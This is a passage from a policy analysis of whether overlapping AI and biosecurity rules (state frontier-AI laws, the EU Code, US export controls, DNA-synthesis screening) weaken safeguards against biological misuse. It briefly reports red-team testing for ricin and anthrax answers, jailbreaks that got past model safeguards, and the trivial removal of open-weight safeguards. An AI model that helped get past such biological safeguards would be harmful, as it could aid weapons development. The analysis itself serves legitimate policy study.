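The closest field with data is cybersecurity, where specialists are also scarce and a large American bank answers to several regulators who examine the same defenses. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, has reported from a survey of their chief information security officers that these officers spend 30% to 50% of their time on regulatory compliance and dealing with examiners. It reported that their teams spend up to 70%.

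If biosecurity teams lost half of their time this way, that would be a serious objection to having several regimes. But the survey relies on the officers' own estimates, and its sponsor wants lighter supervision. It also counts all compliance time, whereas fragmentation adds only the part that a single regulator would not have required. Some compliance time is also security work, such as when a bank fixes a vulnerability on an examiner's orders.

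In 2023 the US Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, invited comments on conflicting and duplicative cybersecurity rules. It received 86 responses from 11 of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors. Many came from trade associations, so the respondents represented more than 15,000 organizations. The office concluded in 2024 that poorly coordinated rules harm security and raise costs.

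That conclusion deserves some weight, because the office's job is to improve security and it had no obvious reason to favor deregulation. But its evidence was the opinions of people who chose to answer a question about duplication. The office did not compare breaches at companies with many regulators to breaches at companies with few.

Frontier developers don't yet face anything like bank supervision, since the state laws mainly require documents. The cybersecurity evidence is therefore more useful as a warning about what could happen if each authority began examining developers separately. A fifth law that accepted an existing framework would add much less work than a fifth team of examiners with its own questions.

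### The 1,134 bills and the $600 billion

Two much larger numbers often cited against the patchwork come from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. CCIA has a stake in the answer because it lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

Only 131 of the 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 became law, according to CCIA. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), which used a different database with 1,065 active bills, also stressed that very few had passed. Most of the new laws deal with specific harms. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that only 26 of them placed broad duties on private companies.

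Hardly any of this concerns biological safeguards. CCIA took its count from a list last updated on July 10, 2025, before any of the three state laws on catastrophic risk had been enacted. The CSIS comparison of such laws covered six state bills, one of them from 2024. Even if the other five were all among the 1,134, they would be less than half a percent of the total. Other AI laws may create work for a developer's lawyers, but a rule on political deepfakes adds none for its virologists.

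The second number, $600 billion, is CCIA's estimate of what preemption would save the federal government by 2035. It has two parts:

- **Cheaper contractors, $39 billion.** CCIA starts from a survey finding that AI makes workers 15% more productive. It assumes that uniform rules would raise the use of AI at professional services firms by 20%, multiplies the two to get a 3% gain, and applies that to $1.3 trillion of federal contracts over ten years.
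- **Higher tax receipts, $561 billion.** CCIA takes a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035. It then counts the 17.3% of the added output that the government would collect in tax.

In the second part, CCIA makes a basic error by crediting preemption with the entire economic effect of AI that Penn Wharton forecasts. This would be correct only if state laws would otherwise eliminate the economic gain from AI. If they reduced it by a tenth, the same arithmetic would give about $56 billion, and CCIA offers no evidence for a tenth either. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also notes that the savings rest on the group's own assumptions.

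The $600 billion includes no estimate of compliance costs at frontier developers or of time lost by biosecurity staff. CCIA's examples are about consultants and accountants who use AI tools in several states. The US Chamber of Commerce's case, as Crenshaw presents it, also draws on evidence from outside biosecurity, a projection that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output. These figures may matter to the wider debate on preemption, but they are not evidence that state laws on catastrophic risk weaken biological safeguards.

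### Whether written duties protect safety work

SB 53's defenders reply that developers were already doing most of the work. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, saying it would formalize what the company and many other frontier developers already did. It noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar policies. Most frontier developers except Meta had also signed the EU Code by then, according to Transformer, and the Code required safety frameworks. In the model's terms, a developer with a good framework had done much of the first regime's work before SB 53 required it.

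Anthropic has a stake in SB 53, because a law that copies its own practice adds little work for it and may add more for a less careful competitor. Its endorsement also covers only one law, and in the same statement it said it would prefer a federal standard to a patchwork. The endorsement is good evidence that SB 53 adds little work for a developer like Anthropic, but it doesn't show how much a fourth or fifth regime would add.

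Defenders also point to the size of the companies. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that SB 53's thresholds captured only three models at signing. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an article from the New York State Senate, calls compliance costs trivial for trillion-dollar companies. This answers the objection about cost, but the diversion claim is about scarce people. A rich developer can hire another compliance lawyer within a month but may need a year to find a virologist who also knows how to attack a language model.

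One reply is that legal duties protect safety staff from pressure by their own employer. Suppose a competitor is about to release a better model, and an executive wants to skip two weeks of biological testing. Without a law, the head of the safety team can only argue that the tests are worth the delay. If the law requires the company to follow its published framework, and the framework promises those tests, she can add that skipping them would be illegal. Anthropic makes a version of this argument, warning that without SB 53, competition could increasingly push developers to cut their safety and disclosure work. Senator Scott Wiener's office similarly said that the bill turns voluntary commitments into a level playing field.

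On this view, time spent on compliance protects the rest of the safety budget. If 200 hours of paperwork prevent a developer from cutting 1,000 hours of testing, safeguards end up stronger even though specialists lose time. The argument is plausible because commercial pressure on testing is strongest just before a release, when a commitment to test matters most. But nobody seems to have measured this effect either, and the argument's main industry advocate had already made these commitments.

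The protection also depends on someone noticing a broken promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group wants stricter rules, but the legislative record supports it on this point. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that legislators had removed independent audits from the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For any large developer under the law, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. An executive who expects a two-week lead to earn more than that might risk the fine, especially if she thinks the violation is unlikely to be discovered.

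A second regulatory regime could make it more likely that someone finds a weak safeguard. The Illinois audit will take specialists some hours, but it will also check whether the developer ran the biological tests in its framework. The duties most worth removing are those that take biologists' time without improving the chance of finding a weak safeguard.

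## When export controls obstruct biological safety testing

Export controls can keep a biologist from taking part in a safety test. Many of the world's leading biosecurity experts are citizens of Canada, Britain or EU countries, and US law limits what an American developer may show them about dangerous pathogens. In a biological safety test, testers try to draw this kind of information out of a model, so a US export rule could hinder tests that the EU Code expects or that a developer has promised under state law.

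### Two sets of export rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The EAR's control list includes many pathogens and the technology for producing them (*Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, Effective Altruism Forum post). "Technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), by three lawyers, two of them formerly at the State Department, is the fullest account of how this affects AI testing. It gives proprietary methods for producing Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or ricin as examples of controlled technology.

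The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology, and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) enforces them. In biology, they apply to agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes and to the "technical data" needed to make those agents. The ITAR cover less biology than the EAR but are stricter, since almost any release of this data to a foreign person requires government approval.

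Both regimes include the deemed export rule, under which releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If a tester in Washington emails controlled results to a British colleague in Palo Alto, she has exported them to Britain.

Neither regime covers ordinary published science, so model output that repeats a textbook is not controlled. But confidential test results generally do not count as published, and a model can combine public facts into guidance that nobody has written down. The most important answers in a safety test are therefore the most likely to need a licence.

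### One evaluation with foreign experts

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has three weeks to test a new model before release. The testers ask it how to make ricin and weaponize anthrax, try to bypass its safeguards, and pass the most dangerous answers to the staff who will fix its classifier. Several of the testers and staff are foreign nationals on work visas, and some of the answers go beyond published science.

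| Step | Who receives the information | Likely regime | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers questions about making ricin | A Canadian virologist on the developer's staff | EAR | Probably none |
| The team discusses those answers | A South African toxicologist | EAR | Probably needed from Commerce |
| A US contractor shares a test protocol that reveals how to weaponize anthrax spores | A British employee of the developer | ITAR | Needed from State |
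| The team circulates its report | A French academic at a US university | Depends on the contents | Probably none under the EAR, needed under the ITAR |
| Staff repair the classifier using the worst answers | A German engineer | Depends on the contents | Same as for the report |

The Canadian probably needs no licence because the EAR let companies share certain biological technologies freely with citizens of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. South Africa is not a member. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but they don't cover controlled information about biological agents.

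A licence from either agency can take a month or more, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. Even if the developer applied for a licence covering the toxicologist on the first day, the answer would probably arrive more than a week after the planned launch. The developer would also have to apply to the State Department for the anthrax protocol.

Developers can avoid some of this delay. Both agencies can issue authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so a developer that plans ahead would wait once instead of before every release. The EAR also have an exception for foreign government agencies that work with the United States or its allies on biodefense, which might cover some tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). However, a multiyear authorization covers only specified information, and nobody knows exactly what a new model will produce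 before it is tested.

The ITAR are a more serious obstacle than the EAR for citizens of allied countries. Bloomfield and colleagues stress how many experts come from Canada, Britain and the EU, but the EAR, which cover most dangerous biology, often require no licence for them. Export controls obstruct testing most when a test involves biology modified for military use, or when the team needs someone from outside the Australia Group.

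The EAR bar US persons anywhere in the world from performing any service they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. An American tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might worry that she has broken this rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think she has not, because testing a model is very different from building a weapon, but they want BIS to confirm this.

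### A legal risk without a known cancelled test

In their view, a developer in this position has three poor choices. It can delay the release while competitors go ahead, test only with US citizens, or share the information without a licence and risk civil and criminal penalties. They also fear that some developers will test less.

When export controls obstruct biological safety testing, a developer can accept a delay, exclude foreign experts or test less. A delay costs the developer money but doesn't weaken the safeguards. Excluding foreign experts weakens them if one of those experts would have spotted a dangerous answer that the Americans missed. Testing less is worse, because the developer may then release a model without knowing what it can do.

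The legal argument is convincing, but the claim about safeguards is a prediction. Bloomfield and colleagues do not name a developer that cancelled or narrowed a biological test, or left out a foreign expert, because of export law. Their example of international work is a paper in *Science*, with authors in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, that exposed weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders and helped to fix them. That project was completed, but the example does not show whether anyone needed a licence for it.

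The best evidence that developers experience this problem is a letter OpenAI sent to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy on October 27, 2025. In it, Lehane (2025) asked for BIS and DDTC either to give general authorizations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks or to confirm that no authorization was needed. Companies could then test with vetted staff without going through "a lengthy license approval process". The request for confirmation suggests that OpenAI was unsure what the law required.

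Lehane did not describe a test that OpenAI had dropped, or report how many licences the company had sought. He also had a reason to present the rules as a burden, since OSTP (2025) had invited the public to suggest regulatory reforms that would promote AI. Still, his request is more specific than most industry complaints about regulation, because it identifies the two agencies, the rule and a remedy. General authorizations for safety testing would also do little for OpenAI's sales.

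The companies can also manage part of the risk themselves. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, which presents work by Khawam and Schnabel's employer, the Law Reform Institute, recommends "technology control plans". Universities, national laboratories and defense contractors already use these plans, which combine staff screening, access limits, training and logs of who saw what. With such a plan, a foreign specialist can stay on the team for most of a test, but the developer would still need a licence to show her controlled information.

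### Liability as a reason to test

Export law may also encourage testing. If a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, the developer may have made an illegal export. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this risk should make companies more careful about what their models can reveal. A developer that tests properly can find dangerous answers and block them before release.

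Just Security describes this liability as strict in civil cases, so a developer might be responsible even if a user tricked the model with a jailbreak. A company could not protect itself by choosing not to test, because ignorance would be no defense. The risk is real for some military information. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, and every model gave answers that would likely count as ITAR-controlled in at least one weapon category. The institute did not check whether the answers would work in practice. It also kept the categories secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any involved biology.

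The incentive depends on whether the developer is legally the exporter, and no agency has settled that. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that a cloud provider does not become the exporter when a customer uses its computing power to create controlled data and sends that data abroad. An AI developer could claim to be in the same position, but the comparison is weak because a cloud customer supplies the expertise, while a language model may supply it for the user.

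Bloomfield and colleagues propose export-control exceptions for approved organizations that test or repair models. The exceptions would cover only foreign experts from low-risk countries and would require staff screening, records and audits. Developers would still be liable if their public models gave the same information to a stranger, so they would keep an incentive to prevent such disclosures.

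### What the government has done since

Neither Commerce nor State appears to have published such an exception or any guidance on biological safety testing of AI models. BIS has addressed other questions about AI exports. On May 31, 2026, for example, it clarified when companies need a licence to export advanced computing equipment to foreign offices of Chinese companies, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight.

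The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could clear up at least some of the uncertainty without new legislation. A company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a particular transaction needs a licence, although a favorable reply does not oblige the bureau to grant a licence later. In a close precedent from 2011, BIS advised that cloud providers do not need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who have access to customers' controlled data, according to Latham & Watkins.

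The government's most visible use of export law shut foreign staff out more completely than the usual rules do. The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both inside the United States and abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered its own foreign employees. The usual rules restrict certain information, but this order restricted the models themselves, so a British tester could not lawfully have asked Fable 5 even a harmless question. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

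Anthropic understood that officials imposed the controls because they were worried about a jailbreak that could help users find software flaws, a concern unrelated to biology. The company disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on June 30, after about 100 US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5.

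The order covered foreign safety testers, since Anthropic mentions no exception for them. AISI had already helped attack Fable's safeguards before launch, but the order would have blocked a second test. It also came before Anthropic had replaced Fable 5's overly broad biology classifier, and any foreign specialist working on the replacement would have lost access to the model for 18 days. Whether this delayed the work is unknown, and no public account identifies a biological test that the order stopped.

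The order also led to stronger protection against the jailbreak that had prompted it. To have the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Export law can therefore force a developer to repair a safeguard, even while it prevents some of the people who could help from using the model.

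In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI for testing, although comparable US organizations did get access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason, but the cause was apparently not a licence rule. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US tests were complete.

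Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had reversed its position by October 11. The episode shows how easily foreign testing can be stopped, because AISI relied on companies to volunteer their models. It is weaker evidence about biological safeguards, since nobody has reported which biological tests AISI would have run on Mythos 5.1 or whether US testers ran equivalent ones.

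### A conflict within federal law

Critics of fragmented regulation are right that one authority's rule can obstruct work that another expects. An American developer could even use export law to justify a weaker evaluation in Europe. If that law ruled out foreign experts, the developer could more easily claim the EU Code's exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

But the EAR and the ITAR are both federal, and so were the June order and the reported White House request. If Congress preempted every state AI law, the South African toxicologist would still need a licence from Commerce, and the British employee would still need one from State. Even Lehane, who complained in the same letter about a patchwork of state rules, introduced his request by noting that federal regulations can also impede safe development.

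A single federal AI law would help only if it also changed the export rules. The Commerce and State Departments could make a narrower fix themselves by creating a joint exception for biological safety tests and committing to a response time for the remaining licences. This fix would not require changes to the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

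## Whether developers and users move to weaker rules

A strict rule offers little protection if the people it targets can avoid it by going elsewhere. Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a location, product design or supplier to fall under weaker rules, and both developers and users could do it. A developer could arrange its business so that a state law no longer covers it. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon could pick whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, without knowing or caring which law applies to it. Unlike an attacker, a developer has to weigh the cost of complying with a rule against the value of the market it covers.

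### Why leaving California gains a developer little

Moving its headquarters and computing clusters from San Francisco to Texas would not necessarily free a developer from SB 53. The law covers developers based on their revenue and the computing power used to train their models, and the move changes neither. As long as the company offers its model to Californians, California has a plausible claim to regulate it. New York's RAISE Act is more explicit about its geographic reach, covering models developed, deployed or operating in the state.

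In September 2026, California adopted a synthetic DNA law that explicitly covers both companies that make the DNA in the state and companies anywhere that sell it to customers there (CalMatters, *AB 1864*, 2026). To escape the law, a company in California would therefore have to leave the state and also stop selling to customers there.

An out-of-state seller could object that the US Constitution gives Congress, not California, the power to regulate trade between states. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026) concluded that the bill should survive this objection. Under the Supreme Court's decisions, a state may regulate sales within its borders even if this affects sellers elsewhere, unless the law favors local businesses or its burden on commerce clearly exceeds the local benefit. The same reasoning would probably protect SB 53, though the committee's view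 does not bind a court.

The developer could also stop serving California. But even Rinehart's highest estimate for the RAISE Act is less than two employees' work in the first year, and no large company would give up California to save that. Developers would have more reason to leave if states began to require safeguards of a given strength, because delaying a launch costs far more than writing a document. Their behavior under the present laws is therefore not a reliable guide to how they would act under stricter ones.

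Developers can also avoid the rules by training below 10^26 FLOP. The states count later rounds of training toward the total, so a developer can't stay exempt by stopping the first run just below the threshold and training the model further afterwards. Unless it has found a more efficient method, staying below the threshold means accepting a weaker model, which is a serious disadvantage for a company competing to have the best one. The option is more tempting for a firm that is slightly behind and could train on either side of the threshold.

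Avoidance of this kind would be hard to prove from training figures. Epoch AI's estimates put far more models between the EU and state thresholds than above both. This pattern could appear even if no developer had considered the law, because most firms can't afford the largest runs and the count probably misses the newest models. A group of models just under the state threshold of 10^26 operations, or a developer that cut short a planned run, would be better evidence.

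A developer cannot avoid the $500 million revenue threshold by moving its model into a subsidiary with no sales, because the threshold includes the revenue of affiliates.

A developer might gain more by finding a lenient examiner than by moving to another jurisdiction. SB 813, a Californian bill, proposed to give developers some protection from lawsuits if a private body had certified them. In *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, a submission to the White House from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) warned that developers would shop for the certifier with the least stringent requirements. The Illinois audit could have a milder form of this problem if developers choose and pay their own auditors. Having fewer regimes would not remove the problem, because a single law is enough to give developers that choice.

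### What the thresholds leave out

Well-funded start-ups with few sales escape most of the state duties without doing anything to avoid them. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, are a larger omission. The Arc Institute, Stanford University and Nvidia announced one of the largest, Evo 2, in February 2025, after training it on more than 128,000 genomes. A chatbot might explain how to grow a known virus, while a future design tool might help someone make a more dangerous one. These tools have narrower uses and data than a large language model, so they need less computing power to become highly capable. *How to prevent AI-enabled bioterrorism*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, therefore warns that compute thresholds can miss them.

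US policy briefly addressed this. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data than for other models. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, and the state laws that followed have no separate biological threshold. NTI reads the EU's disclosure duties as covering design tools, but the EU's rules on severe risks concern general-purpose models, and a tool that only designs proteins may not count as one.

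Developers have done little on their own to make up for gaps in regulation. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reported in 2025 that only a handful of biological design tools had any safeguards, and that users could undo a key safeguard on the first Evo model after its release.

It is unclear how much danger this currently adds. CSIS judged that the most advanced systems of 2025 were well short of being able to design new and dangerous organisms. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) adds that a sequence designed by AI may not work when built. It also describes a federal research policy from July 2026 that covers certain dangerous experiments based on computer designs. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing design tools, unless it involves an entity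 of concern, such as a country of concern.

### The weakest capable model

An attacker has no business to relocate and only needs one model that will help. Economists have a simple way to describe this situation. They had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, in the way that a sea wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. In a correction to the paper, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the weakest-link rule as:

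**X = min xᵢ**

Here *xᵢ* is what person *i* contributes and *X* is what the whole community gets.

For biological misuse, let *xᵢ* be the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards on model *i* stop. An attacker who can use any model will choose the one with the lowest share. Models that are too weak to help with the task don't matter, so let *cᵢ* be a model's capability and *T* the capability that the task needs. The rule becomes:

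**Protection = min xᵢ, counting only models with cᵢ ≥ T**

Take three invented models:

| Model | Capability | Dangerous requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 99% |
| B | 80 | 90% |
| C | 70 | 20% |

If the task needs a capability of 60, all three models are capable enough. The attacker chooses C, so the public's protection is 20%. Suppose a new law makes A's developer raise its figure from 99% to 99.9%. A then lets through a tenth as many dangerous requests, but protection stays at 20% because the attacker still uses C. If C's developer raised its figure to 85%, protection would rise to 85%. Once C passed 90%, the attacker would switch to B.

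Hirshleifer's work offers some hope that contributors will do their part in such a situation. Under the weakest-link rule, the person who contributes least can't rely on others to make up the difference. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer expected free riding to be lowest under this rule and highest under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly supported this.

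AI developers may behave less well, because they don't all have the same stake in the result. C's developer might win users by refusing very little, and would bear only a small part of the harm from an attack. A's developer also has a reason to stop improving its safeguards once they are far ahead of C's, since further work would protect nobody.

### When the attacker cannot choose freely

The example assumes that every model is good enough and that the attacker knows which one is least protected. Both assumptions are too strong.

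If the task needs a capability of 75 instead of 60, C is no longer useful and protection rises to 90%, the rate for B. If it needs 90, only A is useful, and raising A's rate from 99% to 99.9% stops nine-tenths of the dangerous requests that used to get through. Safeguards on the strongest model therefore matter most for tasks that no other model can do. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, covers such tasks.

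This advantage lasts only until other models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in general capability. If the same were true in biology, help that an attacker could get only from a well-protected closed model in January would be available from an open one in May. But the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. The UK AI Security Institute's figure of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks. A four-month delay could still be enough to improve other defenses, such as DNA screening.

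Attackers may also fail to choose the model that stops the fewest dangerous requests, because few people know which one it is and many will use the model they already have. Suppose the task is easy enough for all three models, and 70% of attackers use A, 25% use B and 5% use C. The safeguards would then stop about 93% of dangerous requests. If A stopped only 90% instead of 99%, the total would fall to about 87%. In this case, A's safeguards stop many requests from attackers who don't compare models, but they have no effect on an attacker who seeks out the weakest one.

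Some users persist with a well-protected model. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got past its biological safeguards, including ones meant to keep out users from certain regions. Anthropic called them working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. They would have had little reason to do this if an unprotected model had been just as useful to them. But Anthropic can observe only the people who came to Claude, so its report doesn't show how many others went straight to a less protected model.

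Public evidence on how much developers' safeguards differ is limited, and some of it is old. CSIS cites tests in which DeepSeek's R1 was easier to trick into harmful answers than Western models. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February 2025 that a DeepSeek model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving out hard-to-find information about biological weapons. Amodei runs a competing company, and his remark is too old to describe DeepSeek's current models. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* (2026) still describes Chinese developers as worse than American ones at keeping dangerous biology out of their models' answers, though it does not rank individual companies.

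For open-weight models, the original safeguards matter less than these comparisons suggest. RAND's team found that removing them was trivial and cheap, so if C were an open-weight model, its 20% could fall to almost nothing after release. A law could still make C's developer test the model before release or leave dangerous material out of the training data, but it could not fix copies people had already downloaded.

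### How DNA suppliers compare

Someone with a dangerous design still needs physical DNA, which specialized companies make to order. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. These companies have dealt with uneven rules for longer than AI developers have, and researchers have tested the effects.

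Screening DNA orders puts a company at a disadvantage. It costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer, Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. His company makes synthetic DNA, and he fears losing orders to suppliers that skip screening. He would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on his competitors, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), which sells no DNA, describes the same pressure. It reports that some American companies and many foreign ones skip screening to save money.

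The center calls the cost of screening modest. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends heavily on the likelihood of an attack, which nobody knows well. But even a modest cost can matter to a company whose rival pays nothing, and most of the benefit goes to the public rather than the company.

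In a test of suppliers, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered DNA of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped it (Miller, 2026, *AI Bioweapons*). An attacker who picked one of the 38 at random would have succeeded about 95% of the time, and so would have had hardly any need to search for the weakest supplier. More than 30 leading suppliers have promised to screen voluntarily, according to Hopkins and colleagues. Since only two companies in the test refused, some that do screen probably also shipped the order. If so, making screening compulsory would not be enough without a standard for how well it must work.

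### Who must screen in 2026

The US government began with voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Under President Biden it made screening a condition of federal research funding, through a framework last revised in September 2024. The Trump administration withdrew this approach and ordered a replacement in May 2025, but missed its own deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, suppliers could not be sure what to do. As late as October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) warned that a stricter standard from the old framework would start on October 13 without the promised guidance. It would require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list.

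The White House issued the replacement on November 5. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy will apply in full from October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test how well the screening works. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

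Under this policy, privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A terrorist is unlikely to hold a federal research grant, so the policy can stop one only if suppliers who want federal business decide to screen all their customers, and nothing requires them to. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

California's law covers private buyers. A supplier that makes DNA in the state or sells it there must follow the 2024 federal framework and publish a statement that it does so, or pay up to $5,000 a day. The federal government has since replaced that framework. Under the May 18, 2026, version of the bill, only the 2024 text would count until the legislature changed the law, so a supplier may need to follow the old federal standard in California while it seeks certification under the new one.

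Critics of a patchwork predict this sort of problem, and Governor Gavin Newsom raised it when he vetoed an earlier screening bill in 2021, partly over its funding. He questioned whether "a patchwork of state and federal regulations on biosecurity" suited an international problem. But the two standards have a lot in common. Both call for checks on sequences and customers, require reports of suspicious orders, and apply to sequences of 50 nucleotides or more. Following both adds some work for suppliers, but probably little compared with the benefit of covering buyers whom the federal policy leaves out.

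Gammack makes the stronger objection that state rules are easy to get around. A supplier can't escape California's law by moving to Nevada, because the law applies to sales in California wherever the supplier is based. But it wouldn't cover a sale to an attacker in Nevada. The New York Assembly passed a bill on DNA suppliers in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers*, but a second state law would still leave most of the country uncovered.

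Many people therefore want Congress to act. The *Open Letter* (2026) that the biotechnology magazine GEN published in June calls for mandatory screening. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. AI companies can easily support this rule because its costs fall on DNA suppliers, but many of those suppliers want it too. NTI has asked Congress to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier selling to US and foreign customers.

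A US screening law would not cover foreign suppliers that sell only outside the United States. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) write in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that screening is now central to biosecurity policy in the United States, Britain, the EU and New Zealand. Many suppliers elsewhere, especially in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's suppliers at about 34% and warns that customers could send orders to more permissive countries. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, arguing that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American buyers.

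Screening may not need to cover every supplier if attackers can't tell which ones would fill a dangerous order. By 2030, the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% screened and nine in ten of those did it well, 72% of suppliers would stop a dangerous order. An attacker who had to guess would usually fail, but one who knew which suppliers made up the other 28% would always succeed. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want suppliers and governments not to disclose which companies might let an order through.

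AI developers would find it much harder than DNA suppliers to keep attackers unsure which companies will refuse them. Anyone can try several chatbots in an afternoon, and a refusal usually has no further consequences, although account monitoring may catch some people. A suspicious DNA order, by contrast, can lead to a report to the FBI.

### Different rules and missing rules

Some of these gaps exist because one authority requires less than another. Others exist because few authorities have made any rule, or because a rule on developers comes too late to help.

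| Gap | Who covers it now | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | The EU, but not the three states | Different rules |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP from developers with under $500 million in revenue | The EU; the states impose only basic duties | Different rules |
| DNA sold to private buyers in the United States | California, but not the federal policy | Different rules in California, no rule in most other states |
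| Biological design tools | Almost nobody | No rule |
| DNA suppliers in countries without a screening duty | Nobody, unless they sell to a market that requires it | No rule |
| Copies of open-weight models | Some laws cover the developer, but the copies are out of its control | Limits of any rule on developers |

A common standard could close the gaps caused by different rules, but only if it adopted the stricter rules. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP to match the states, the rules would be more uniform but would cover fewer models. A careful attacker would gain little from these differences as long as a model without safeguards could do what he needed. For tasks that open-weight models can do, mandatory DNA screening would probably do more to stop him than another state law on frontier developers, because he would still need the DNA.

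## Whether the strictest rule becomes the common standard

Differences between rules would matter much less if developers followed the strictest one everywhere. Defenders of having several regimes expect this. They argue that a company selling one product in many places builds it to the toughest standard it faces, so each stricter rule raises protection even for people whose own government has done nothing. If this ratchet effect works for biological misuse safeguards, a demanding European rule would also make it harder to misuse a model in Texas or Brazil.

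### From California to Brussels

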